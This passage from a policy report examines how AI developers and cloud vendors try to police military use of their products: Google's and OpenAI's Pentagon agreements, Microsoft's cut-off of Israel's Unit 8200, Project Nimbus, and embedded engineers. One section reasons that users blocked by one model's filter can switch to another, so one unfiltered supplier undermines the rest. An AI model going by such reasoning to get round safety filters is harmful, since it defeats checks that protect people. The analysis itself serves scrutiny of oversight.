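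Walker also argued that governments can already run open-source AI on their own systems for national security. That is a good reason to doubt that a refusal by Google would keep AI out of the military, but a weaker reason to give up conditions on Gemini, since the Pentagon evidently wanted Gemini as well.

According to 王's Chinese-language account, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (2026), Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deployed its AI. Kirsch may not have known what colleagues with security clearances in Google's public-sector division could see. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Google's reply to the BBC, which was that it checks its contracts with public bodies for compliance with its AI principles and its rules on acceptable use.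 Such a review can stop Google from signing a bad contract, but it does not show how the government uses the AI afterwards.

Google pledged in its 2018 AI principles not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. It still turns down some military projects. For example, it left a Pentagon drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review.

### Eight suppliers and one developer's leverage

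Four days after Google signed, the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies: Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (which had merged with xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection AI, a startup that had not yet announced a commercial product. Early reports counted six or seven companies because they treated Google separately or appeared before Oracle joined the list. The agreements cover systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7, but the Pentagon did not specify which products it was buying, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

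The Pentagon said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Its difficulty in replacing Claude quickly had shown the risk of depending on one developer. With several approved models available, the Pentagon can move work between them much faster, so a developer that threatens to leave has less leverage.

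The Pentagon's eight agreements are not interchangeable as sources of models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are mainly valuable here as cloud providers, and two of them may host the same OpenAI models. Nvidia is best known for chips, though it also releases open-weight models. For the most capable closed models, the Pentagon's real alternatives are probably OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. If two of those three insisted on the same limit, the Pentagon would face a difficult choice.

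Tom's Hardware reports that Sam Altman asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the terms that OpenAI had received. Common terms would have reduced companies' incentive to compete by dropping safeguards. Google's reported terms are weaker than OpenAI's, but Walker told staff that the company would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs". Each company can point to the others' contracts when its staff object.

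Google also had commercial reasons to be flexible. It held about 14% of the cloud market in late 2025, against 28% for Amazon and 21% for Microsoft, and was further behind in classified work. Its internal target was roughly $2 billion of defence bookings between 2025 and 2027. Because it was trying to catch up, Google was badly placed to demand limits that its rivals had not secured.

Having several suppliers on one network can also weaken each supplier's safeguards, because a user blocked by one model can try another. Suppose three models each block 90% of attempts at a forbidden use, and their errors are independent. A user who tries one model succeeds 10% of the time. A user who tries all three succeeds at least once 27% of the time, because all three block the attempt only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real filters tend to miss some of the same things, so the increase would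 be smaller. But if one developer removes its filter at the government's request, the other two filters provide very little protection, because users can switch to the unfiltered model.

Users of the Pentagon's unclassified portal already have this kind of choice. Vincent reported that Gemini became the first model there in December 2025 and that Grok and ChatGPT followed in August.

Competition answers part of the military's case against vendor limits. A commander who can switch models is less affected when one of them refuses a task, so the Pentagon could now keep a supplier with stricter rules for the work those rules allow. Its policy rules this out by requiring every supplier to accept "any lawful use."

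Google's own history shows that one company's refusal may achieve little. Google had a contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI, but let it expire in 2018 after about 4,000 employees signed a petition. Palantir took over the work, and by 2026 the military was using Maven to help select targets in Iran.

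## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200: a cloud vendor withdraws service

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off part of the service it was selling to the Israeli military, after finding evidence that supported press reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. According to Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025), no US technology company had done this since the war in Gaza began. The case is a better test of the power to withdraw than Google's exit from Project Maven, because Microsoft acted while the customer was still using the service, whereas Google let a contract run out.

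The customer was Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, although Microsoft has never publicly named it as the unit that lost service. The dispute concerned storage and AI services such as translation on Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud, rather than a frontier model. Because Microsoft ran the cloud itself, it could shut off these services, an ability Anthropic lacked.

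### From a clean review to a cut-off

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Associated Press' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reports that the military used Azure to compile intercepted calls and messages, which it transcribed, translated and checked against its own AI systems for targeting air strikes. Internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200.

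Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to help. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service.

On 6 August The Guardian and two partners, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, published a much more specific allegation. It was based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. They reported that in late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate area within Azure. The unit had previously stored the calls of tens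 of thousands of suspects on its own servers, and Azure gave it enough space to store the calls of millions of people.

The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources told them that the unit's recordings had been used to help plan lethal air strikes in Gaza.

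Microsoft replied that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it sold cloud and translation services to the defence ministry.

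On 15 August Microsoft opened a second review and gave it to the law firm Covington & Burling, because the new allegations were "additional and precise". It announced the cut-off on 25 September, before the review finished. Brad Smith, its president, told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" specified subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services.

### The evidence in Microsoft's own records

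Microsoft made this decision without opening any of the ministry's files. According to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), the investigators worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and also used AI services.

| Possible evidence | What Microsoft could learn from it |
|---|---|
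| Its own usage and financial records | How much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands, and its use of AI services |
| Its employees' emails, messages and documents | What staff had written about the work |
| The ministry's files on Azure | Nothing, because Microsoft's privacy commitments ruled out opening them |
| Software on the ministry's own servers and devices | Nothing, because Microsoft has no view of them |
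| Israel's government cloud, which other companies support | Nothing, for the same reason |

Usage records are a poor way to spot surveillance. A phone company that archived and transcribed its customer-service calls could run up a bill similar to that of an intelligence agency recording a population's calls. Microsoft knew this customer was a defence ministry, but a ministry has many innocent reasons to store a lot of data.

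This probably helps explain why the first review missed what the second found. Microsoft presumably had much the same storage records in May, but by August the journalists had told it which unit to examine, what kind of data was involved and where the servers were. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Microsoft had good reasons for its policy of limiting its own access to customers' files. Hospitals and newspapers use the same cloud, and few would trust a company that searched a customer's files whenever someone made an accusation. But the policy also meant Microsoft had to rely on outsiders to learn that a customer was storing intercepted calls.

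Even a full search of Azure would not have shown whether an officer had used a translated call from Azure to choose a target on a military computer. Microsoft says it cannot see what happens on such computers. The company said in May that militaries typically use their own software, or a defence contractor's, for such operations.

### What stopped and where the data went

The cut-off was narrow. Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services, including translation, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the surveillance from moving to one of them. Hossam Nasr, a former employee who organises the protest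 group No Azure for Apartheid, called the decision a "significant and unprecedented win" but said it affected "a small subset of services to only one unit".

Access Now complained in *Microsoft come clean about your ties to the Israeli military* that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it suspended or which remained active. Without this information, outsiders cannot check whether the suspension covered everything Unit 8200 was using for surveillance.

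The unit had apparently moved its data before Microsoft withdrew service. The Guardian reported that the unit kept up to 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre and hastily moved it after the August article, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* also cited accounts that the unit had withdrawn its data before the disconnection. All Israel News reported that, according to an Israeli military radio journalist, the unit had prepared for the ban and was still operating.

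Seven weeks passed between the article and the cut-off, which was more than enough time to move that much data. A connection carrying 100 gigabits a second could transfer 8,000 terabytes in about a week. Some of the delay came from treating the customer fairly, since Microsoft wanted evidence before it acted and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was legitimate. A faster cut-off might have kept the recordings on Microsoft's servers, but Microsoft would have had to disable a military's systems based on a newspaper article.

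Microsoft does not seem to know where the data went. Its final summary cites "public reporting" as its source for the ministry's apparent plan to move the data to a competitor.

### What the cut-off achieved

Microsoft said its principle was not to provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The cut-off served that principle by ending the company's part in the project, at least through the subscriptions it disabled, but there is little sign that the surveillance stopped.

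An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an opinion article, claimed that the decision had already affected signals intelligence. Both claims are a little convenient, because an official would want to reassure the public and the article called for action against dependence on foreign companies. Israel Hayom took a middle position, that the unit would keep collecting intelligence but might analyse it less efficiently for a while. This seems more plausible, because copying recordings to a new cloud is much easier than rebuilding the tools that search and translate them.

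The cut-off may have reduced Microsoft's leverage in the longer run. By May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as desktop software. If the ministry's most sensitive work is now elsewhere, Microsoft has much less service to withdraw in a future dispute. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted a smaller one.

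Lawfare observed that private companies may now use "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. Other governments that see Microsoft's withdrawal as a warning will look for a supplier that has promised not to use one.

### Project Nimbus

Israel had apparently obtained such a promise from Google and Amazon. In 2021 the two companies won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the same three publications reported on leaked finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. According to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, the contract prohibits Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service.

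The Nimbus contract reportedly also guards against foreign courts and governments. Dawn's *Israel demanded Google, Amazon use secret code to bypass legal obligations* (2025) describes a secret code, or "winking mechanism", that the companies agreed to use to get round legal obligations in other countries. Israeli officials had worried about foreign law in Unit 8200's case too. According to +972 Magazine, the justice ministry warned in a 2022 opinion that European human rights laws could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Under Nimbus, Google and Amazon built data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators.

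When The Intercept asked Google how the Nimbus contract could include work with arms makers, a spokesperson said that Israeli ministries using it "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". She added that the work was not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel's leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services*. Amazon declined to comment.

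Google's first assurance could be true even if the reporting is right. Israel may have agreed to follow Google's terms while Google agreed not to restrict service if Israel broke them. Google would then have no way to enforce its terms, much as in its reported agreement with the Pentagon. The second assurance is harder to accept, because an earlier investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which Responsible Statecraft carried, found that since at least October 2023, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had been serving army units that handle classified information. But some of that work may have been outside Nimbus.

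If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon, and if Nimbus covers them, Amazon could not withdraw service as Microsoft did without breaching its contract. In that case, Microsoft's enforcement of its rule would have led Unit 8200 to move the data to a company that had agreed not to enforce its own. EFF, a digital rights group, has urged Google and Amazon to follow Microsoft's example, but the reported contract would make that very difficult.

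### Who inside Microsoft knew

Some Microsoft employees may have been able to recognise the surveillance years before the company acted. By early 2022 its engineers were working with Unit 8200 every day, according to documents +972 Magazine described, and some of them had served in the unit. An intelligence source said executives at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", since the unit had told them that it was running out of server space and that the files were audio.

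In spring 2026 Microsoft sent a team to Israel to examine the local branch. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* cites sources who said the inquiry looked at whether employees there had fully informed the company's leadership. The branch's general manager, Alon Haimovich, and several other managers left in May. Globes and Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* both linked his departure to the inquiry, and Ynet reported that headquarters feared other bodies were breaching its terms with the branch's knowledge. Microsoft announced that Haimovich was leaving after four years but declined to comment further. If the unnamed sources are right, part of the company's problem was that staff in Israel did not pass on information they had.

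Microsoft closed the inquiry in June with its factual findings unchanged. It said it would strengthen its checks before signing national security contracts and periodically review how its policies apply as projects or political circumstances change. It also said it would give employees more guidance on when to raise concerns, which they can already do anonymously through a "Trusted Technology Review" portal that the company introduced after the cut-off.

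The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported that Microsoft is also reviewing how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. Microsoft did not explain what had gone wrong. Employees with a foreign government's clearance may have known things that they could not legally tell headquarters, or thought they could not.

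None of these changes lets Microsoft look at what a customer stores, so the company is relying on asking better questions before it signs a contract and on employees speaking up afterwards. Employees may be wary of doing so, because Microsoft had fired some who protested over Gaza. Reporting a breach is different from disrupting a conference, but an engineer may not trust the company to make that distinction.

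Pressure on Microsoft has continued. On 1 July 2026 Ynet reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and had urged colleagues to act. That month IPJC (2026), a faith-based justice group, published a shareholder proposal arguing that weak human rights checks expose Microsoft to legal, operational and reputational risks.

On 7 December two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's hosting of an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work or medical care. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the groups relied on a whistleblower's internal records, which Amnesty International's Security Lab had reviewed. The regulator has yet to assess this separate allegation, which also became public through a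 leak.

### Why a US classified cloud is different

A vendor can withdraw service on a commercial cloud, but that power does not let it see misuse. Microsoft could disable the subscriptions without anyone's permission because it ran the machines, many of which were in Europe, beyond Israel's control. On a US classified cloud, a developer that does not own the machines may be unable to cut off service, as Anthropic found with Claude.

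A cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon can cut off service more directly. But if it tried to cut off a Pentagon unit during a war, the government could threaten to compel it to continue, as Hegseth threatened Anthropic, or exclude it from future work as a supply-chain risk. Israel had no comparable power over a US company's servers in the Netherlands.

Misuse by the US military would also be less likely to become public. The Guardian and its partners relied on leaked company documents and on intelligence officers who were willing to talk. An American who disclosed similar details from a classified network could go to prison. European privacy regulators, whose fines Microsoft reportedly feared, would have little authority over US military data held in the United States.

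The government might classify even the kind of usage records that helped Microsoft. A developer that charges by usage could still receive monthly totals, which would show a sudden jump in use but not the reason for it.

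## Engineers embedded with military units

An engineer with a security clearance who works inside a military unit could ask why the unit's use of a model had suddenly doubled. OpenAI counts such engineers among the safeguards in its Pentagon agreement, but their main job is to make the product useful to the customer.

### From Palantir to the AI developers

Palantir created the role of forward-deployed engineer and took the name from military units stationed at the front. According to Georgia Southern University's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026), these engineers arrive after the customer signs the contract and often work on the customer's site, with its data and under its security rules. They write code, unlike consultants who only advise. They also tell their employer what customers need. For example, if an engineer builds the same workaround for three customers, the company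 should probably make it a standard feature.

Palantir believed that its staff could not understand the hardest problems from an office in Silicon Valley, according to *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* The venture capital firm a16z writes that Palantir's engineers often spend months inside a customer's organisation. Some work well outside the data centre. A Palantir job listed by the recruitment site Clera involves small teams that install software at the "tactical edge", on hardware as compact as a single server blade.

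Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta were all advertising for forward-deployed engineers. Most of these jobs are presumably unrelated to the military.

### Where OpenAI's engineers may go

OpenAI promises the Pentagon cleared forward-deployed engineers, who will help the government use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers, who will be "in the loop". Sam Altman told employees that he wanted the researchers to track how the technology is used and advise the government on risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). OpenAI has not said what the researchers are allowed to tell the company.

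Much of this was unsettled when OpenAI announced the deal. Days later its national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. OpenAI and the Pentagon had given themselves three months to work out the technical safety mechanisms and specific deployments.

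The Intercept found a clause in the contract amendment of 27 February under which OpenAI will embed engineers in the military to help government employees set up and use its system. The engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that one of these, Central Command, used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran. OpenAI's engineers could therefore work in the headquarters where officers choose targets, although no public source shows that any have done so.

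The clause describes the engineers' purpose as assistance. Any duty to inspect would have to appear elsewhere in the contract, perhaps in the "System Oversight" section that the government redacted.

The July 2025 contracts already gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI a good deal of contact with the military. All four agreed to advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy, brief officials on how their models perform, forecast the risks of future models, and join tabletop exercises that simulate real situations. Google was also to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use the technology.

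These duties let the companies warn officers about a model's weaknesses before anyone relies on it. But none of the duties The Intercept described involves checking what a unit has done with a model.

### What an engineer can see

An engineer can learn facts that a classifier cannot, such as whether anyone reviews a model's answers and where its data came from. Dario Amodei pointed out the same limits of classifiers in his leaked memo about OpenAI's deal. He later apologised for the memo (Fortune, 2026), but this point is technically sound.

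Suppose a headquarters asks an engineer to connect a model to a database of phone locations and turn the results into a list of suspects for officers to approve. The engineer has to learn what the database contains and where the list goes next, which may reveal whether the phones belong to Americans and whether the headquarters bought the data from a broker. The engineer will also know whether an officer must open each record or can approve the whole list with one click.

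The tools connected to a model are an especially useful indication of how dangerous it could be. A model that can only search a library of reports is much less dangerous than one that can enter coordinates into strike-planning software. A unit may send thousands of prompts a day but connect only a few dozen tools, so an engineer could review all the connections in an afternoon.

Complaints about refusals are another good source of information for embedded engineers. An analyst who would not volunteer the details of a questionable project may still complain that the model keeps refusing to compile files on named people. The engineer can then ask what the files are for.

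An embedded engineer's job is to resolve the unit's complaints about the model. The Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates", at least in a draft that OpenAI says it rejected. If an engineer reports that the model refuses a certain request, OpenAI could treat the report as a warning about a forbidden use or as a bug, and the unit that complained will want it treated as a bug.

What an embedded engineer can see also depends on how much of the software the engineer's company supplies. Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, wrote that language models usually make up about 10% to 20% of an application built by Palantir. An Anthropic engineer assigned to Claude's share of such an application might not see where the data came from or what happened to Claude's answer, while a Palantir engineer would. OpenAI's engineers may be able to see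 more, because a source cited by The Decoder said the company is not working with Palantir on Pentagon projects.

### Twelve engineers and sixty sites

Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published how many engineers will embed or how many sites will use the models. Suppose that 60 military sites use a model around the clock and the developer has 12 cleared engineers who each work 42 hours a week.

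- Hours of operation across all sites: 60 × 168 = 10,080 a week
- Hours with an engineer on site: 12 × 42 = 504 a week
- Share of operating hours with an engineer present: 504 ÷ 10,080 = 5%

If a misuse happened at a random time and place, there would be a one-in-twenty chance that an engineer was in the building. Even then, the engineer would probably be working on something else. Covering every site at every hour would take 240 engineers.

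If the developer keeps each of its 12 engineers at one site, each will know that site well, but the other 48 sites will have no engineer. If each engineer rotates among five sites, every site gets a little over eight hours a week. Rotation gives an engineer a chance to notice a surveillance project that runs for months at any site, but it doesn't improve the odds of catching a single bad prompt.

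A developer also learns little from an engineer's visit about what happens afterwards. The engineer might build a workflow in which an officer reviews every name, and then move to another base. The unit could later remove the review or connect a second database. If the model is available through an API, a government programmer or another contractor could make either change without telling the developer.

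Some programmes will be closed to the engineer. The military keeps its most sensitive work in compartments, including special access programmes, each of which admits only people approved for it, so a Top Secret clearance alone is not enough. An engineer could spend a year at a headquarters without entering an office down the hall where people use the same model. Some of the uses a developer would most want to know about are likely to be in such offices.

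### Who the engineer may tell

An engineer who discovers a forbidden use may not be free to report it to the developer. Under US rules, a person may receive classified information only with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", meaning that an authorised government task requires that person to have the information. The engineer must keep the information secret even after leaving the job. An engineer who discloses it unlawfully can lose their clearance and career, and in serious cases can go to prison.

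The engineer's manager may have no clearance at all. Companies that do classified work must have some cleared senior officials, so OpenAI presumably has executives who could receive a classified report, but they would also need a reason to know the details. A contractor may generally share classified information among its cleared staff when they need it to perform the contract. An engineer therefore has a good basis for telling a cleared safety researcher about a breach if the contract makes monitoring the red lines part of the work, and a much weaker one if it covers only technical help.

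An embedded engineer could give an uncleared executive a vague warning, such as "ask the Pentagon about that command", but even the fact that the command uses the model for a particular purpose may be secret.

An engineer could lawfully take evidence of wrongdoing to the Pentagon's inspector general, who has staff cleared to receive it. The law also lets employees of intelligence contractors bring urgent concerns to Congress's intelligence committees through an inspector general. Federal law protects many employees of defence contractors from retaliation when they report lawbreaking or abuse of authority connected with a contract, but it gives them no new right to disclose classified information.

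These channels work best for reporting illegal conduct. If a unit uses a model in a way that is legal but crosses the developer's red line, an inspector general might reasonably treat this as a contract dispute. Even if a complaint succeeds, the developer might not find out, because the inspector general answers to the defense secretary and Congress and has no general duty to tell a supplier what an investigation found.

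### The question after the Caracas raid

Anthropic's experience in early 2026 suggests that a company can be hurt even by asking about a use of its AI. Anthropic and Palantir talked after the January raid on Caracas that captured Nicolás Maduro, but accounts differ on what Anthropic asked.

In the mildest version, reported by The Wall Street Journal and summarised in SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had deployed Claude. Albergotti adds that they spoke during a regular check-in between the two companies. A Palantir executive took the exchange to mean that Anthropic disapproved, and reported it to the Pentagon, according to a senior defence official.

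A senior administration official gave a more pointed account in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The official said an Anthropic executive had asked whether Claude was used in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot".

Emil Michael went further in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), saying that Anthropic was "trying to get classified information" and had implied that it might withdraw Claude or add a guardrail to block an operation. He said the Palantir executive had worried about the safety of future missions.

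Anthropic called the account of the exchange false. It said it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". When Hegseth raised the subject in person on 24 February, Amodei again denied that Anthropic had expressed concerns to Palantir, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

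The two sides could be describing the same conversation. An engineer who wants to know how a model performed has to ask how people used it, and a listener who expects moral objections may mistake the question for one. The Pentagon's version relies on a Palantir executive's inference and became public through officials who were then in a contract dispute. Anthropic also had a reason to make the exchange sound routine. Neither participant has given a public account.

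Michael's claim of an implied threat has the least support, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic took no further action after asking its question. His complaint about classified information is more reasonable, because details of a raid are secret and a supplier doesn't have a need to know them just because it is curious. But the Palantir employee could have protected the secret by declining to answer, so there was no need to punish Anthropic for asking.

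Anthropic depended on Palantir to learn how the military used Claude, but Palantir also told the military that Anthropic was asking, which was unhelpful for a safeguard. According to Albergotti, Palantir makes a principle of not trying to control how the US government uses its technology. It therefore had little reason to monitor that use for Anthropic.

An embedded engineer would have one advantage, because the Pentagon would already have cleared them to know about some of the work. But the engineer would also know that one question became part of the Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic, and Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let any company object to individual uses. An engineer who wants to keep the post may therefore decide not to ask whether the model helped plan a particular strike.

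### The power to stop a use

No public term of OpenAI's agreement lets an embedded engineer stop a particular use. The company would make any decision to terminate the contract. The engineer can refuse to build something and can try to persuade the officer in charge. Under federal contracting rules, only the government may command troops or direct government employees, so a contractor's engineer can't order an analyst to stop using a system.

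Some engineers might have the passwords to disable a system. If an engineer disabled one during an operation without permission, it would be the kind of interference Michael warned about, and the engineer could face prosecution.

Microsoft's "digital escorts" had more authority than this but often lacked the skill to use it well. The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but Microsoft relied on engineers around the world, including in China, to maintain its cloud. It therefore used cleared Americans as go-betweens on unclassified systems at Impact Levels 4 and 5, an arrangement ProPublica revealed in 2025.

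An engineer in China would open a request for a job such as updating a firewall. An escort in the United States would accept the request and meet the engineer on a video call. The engineer would send commands, and the escort would paste them into the Pentagon's system. If something looked malicious, the escort could end the session and file an incident report.

Escorts often could not tell whether an engineer was doing something malicious. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised the escort job starting at $18 an hour. It mainly required a Secret clearance, and technical skills were preferred but not required. The contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell", one escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the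 system, said escorts would have no idea if a script with the harmless name "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the federal government, had already advised that people who escort uncleared maintenance workers should be cleared and "technically qualified".

Microsoft said escorts receive training, its global staff had no direct access to customer data, and an internal process reviews requests for safety. Insight Global said it tests candidates' technical abilities. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, cited audit logs as a further protection. ProPublica did not find that any engineer had used the arrangement for an attack, so the escorts may have been adequate for ordinary work, although an undetected attack would leave much the same public record.

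The Pentagon apparently didn't understand what it had approved. Microsoft's security plan, which ProPublica obtained, doesn't mention foreign engineers, although Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement. After the first report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon work, and Hegseth announced an audit and an investigation, according to ProPublica. In September 2025 the Pentagon banned cloud vendors from using staff in China on its systems and required a digital record of maintenance by other foreign engineers, ProPublica reported. Microsoft would not tell ProPublica whether it still used escorts.

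OpenAI's engineers should understand the model far better than an $18-an-hour escort understands a cloud server, but they may know much less about the military work around it. An engineer can see that officers approve a target list in thirty seconds, but may not know whether another team spent the previous day checking the same targets. To judge whether the targets were checked properly, a developer would need people who understand both the model and military targeting, and few people do.

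### Helper and inspector

Embedded engineers can still do a lot of good. An engineer who hears about a doubtful project while the unit is planning it can raise the issue weeks before it becomes a breach of contract. Engineers can also design the system to make misuse harder, for example by requiring an officer to open each record before approving a target and logging how long the review took. Much of the benefit would come from informal advice. If an analyst is about to rely on a model to estimate distances, which it often gets wrong, an engineer at the next desk can warn them, and the analyst can change the method that afternoon.

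Commanders should welcome this kind of help because it makes their work more accurate, but they are less likely to welcome an engineer who objects to a lawful project that works as intended.

An engineer embedded with a military unit could have reasons not to report misuse. OpenAI pays the engineer's salary and probably wants the unit to use its product more, while the Pentagon decides whether the engineer may enter the building. If the engineer reported misuse, the company could lose a contract and the engineer could lose the posting. The engineer may also have built the workflow being misused, and would then be reporting on their own work.

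OpenAI's interest in defence work is growing. In November 2026 it hired Dan Driscoll, two months after he left his post as Army secretary. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, said the new role could raise conflict-of-interest concerns (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). The hire gives OpenAI one more reason to stay on good terms with its military customer, though it does not show that the company would ignore a warning from an engineer.

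Microsoft's work with Unit 8200 is a discouraging precedent. Its engineers were reportedly in daily contact with the unit, but by the company's account, headquarters did not learn of the surveillance from them.

Some critics object to how closely the engineers work with the military. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI and war, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance and killing. She thinks this casts doubt on the limits the companies claim to have set. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that the state is obliged to make decisions about targeting and the limits on military AI, and that private companies should not make them. Hegseth also opposes a corporate veto, but for very different reasons. Khlaaf would rather have independent experts assess the risks than rely on companies to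 report the dangers of their own products.

OpenAI could reduce the conflict by separating its two groups of cleared staff. Its safety researchers could report to someone with no responsibility for sales, and the contract could give them access to tool connections and refusal logs at every site. The Pentagon could also agree not to remove a researcher for asking how a unit used the model. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has announced such terms.

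## Drone swarms: can a model in the cloud direct a weapon?

OpenAI argues that its cloud-only agreement keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons because such weapons "would require edge deployment". This argument is sound for a drone that searches for targets on its own after an enemy has jammed its radio, but much weaker for a swarm that stays in contact with a data centre until shortly before it attacks.

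### What the Pentagon counts as autonomous

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from the person operating it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Many familiar weapons are semi-autonomous. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, described one to Schneider in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot decides that an enemy radar is a legitimate target and launches a missile, which later switches on a seeker, finds the radar and destroys it. Nobody controls the missile after launch, but a person chose its target.

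A semi-autonomous weapon may also find and track possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, and decide when to fire. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but "all tanks of this model" is too broad to count as a group. This distinction can be hard to apply to drones. An officer who orders an attack on "the six launchers on that ridge" has selected a group. An order to attack "any launcher in the valley" probably names a class, even if the drones hit the same six launchers. Tan (2026) argues for updating the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

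Neither definition depends on where the computer is. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can attack without further input, even if an operator can watch and override it. That operator needs some connection to the weapon, so an autonomous weapon can have a data link. OpenAI's claim therefore has to rest on the practical point that links fail in battle, not on the Pentagon's definition.

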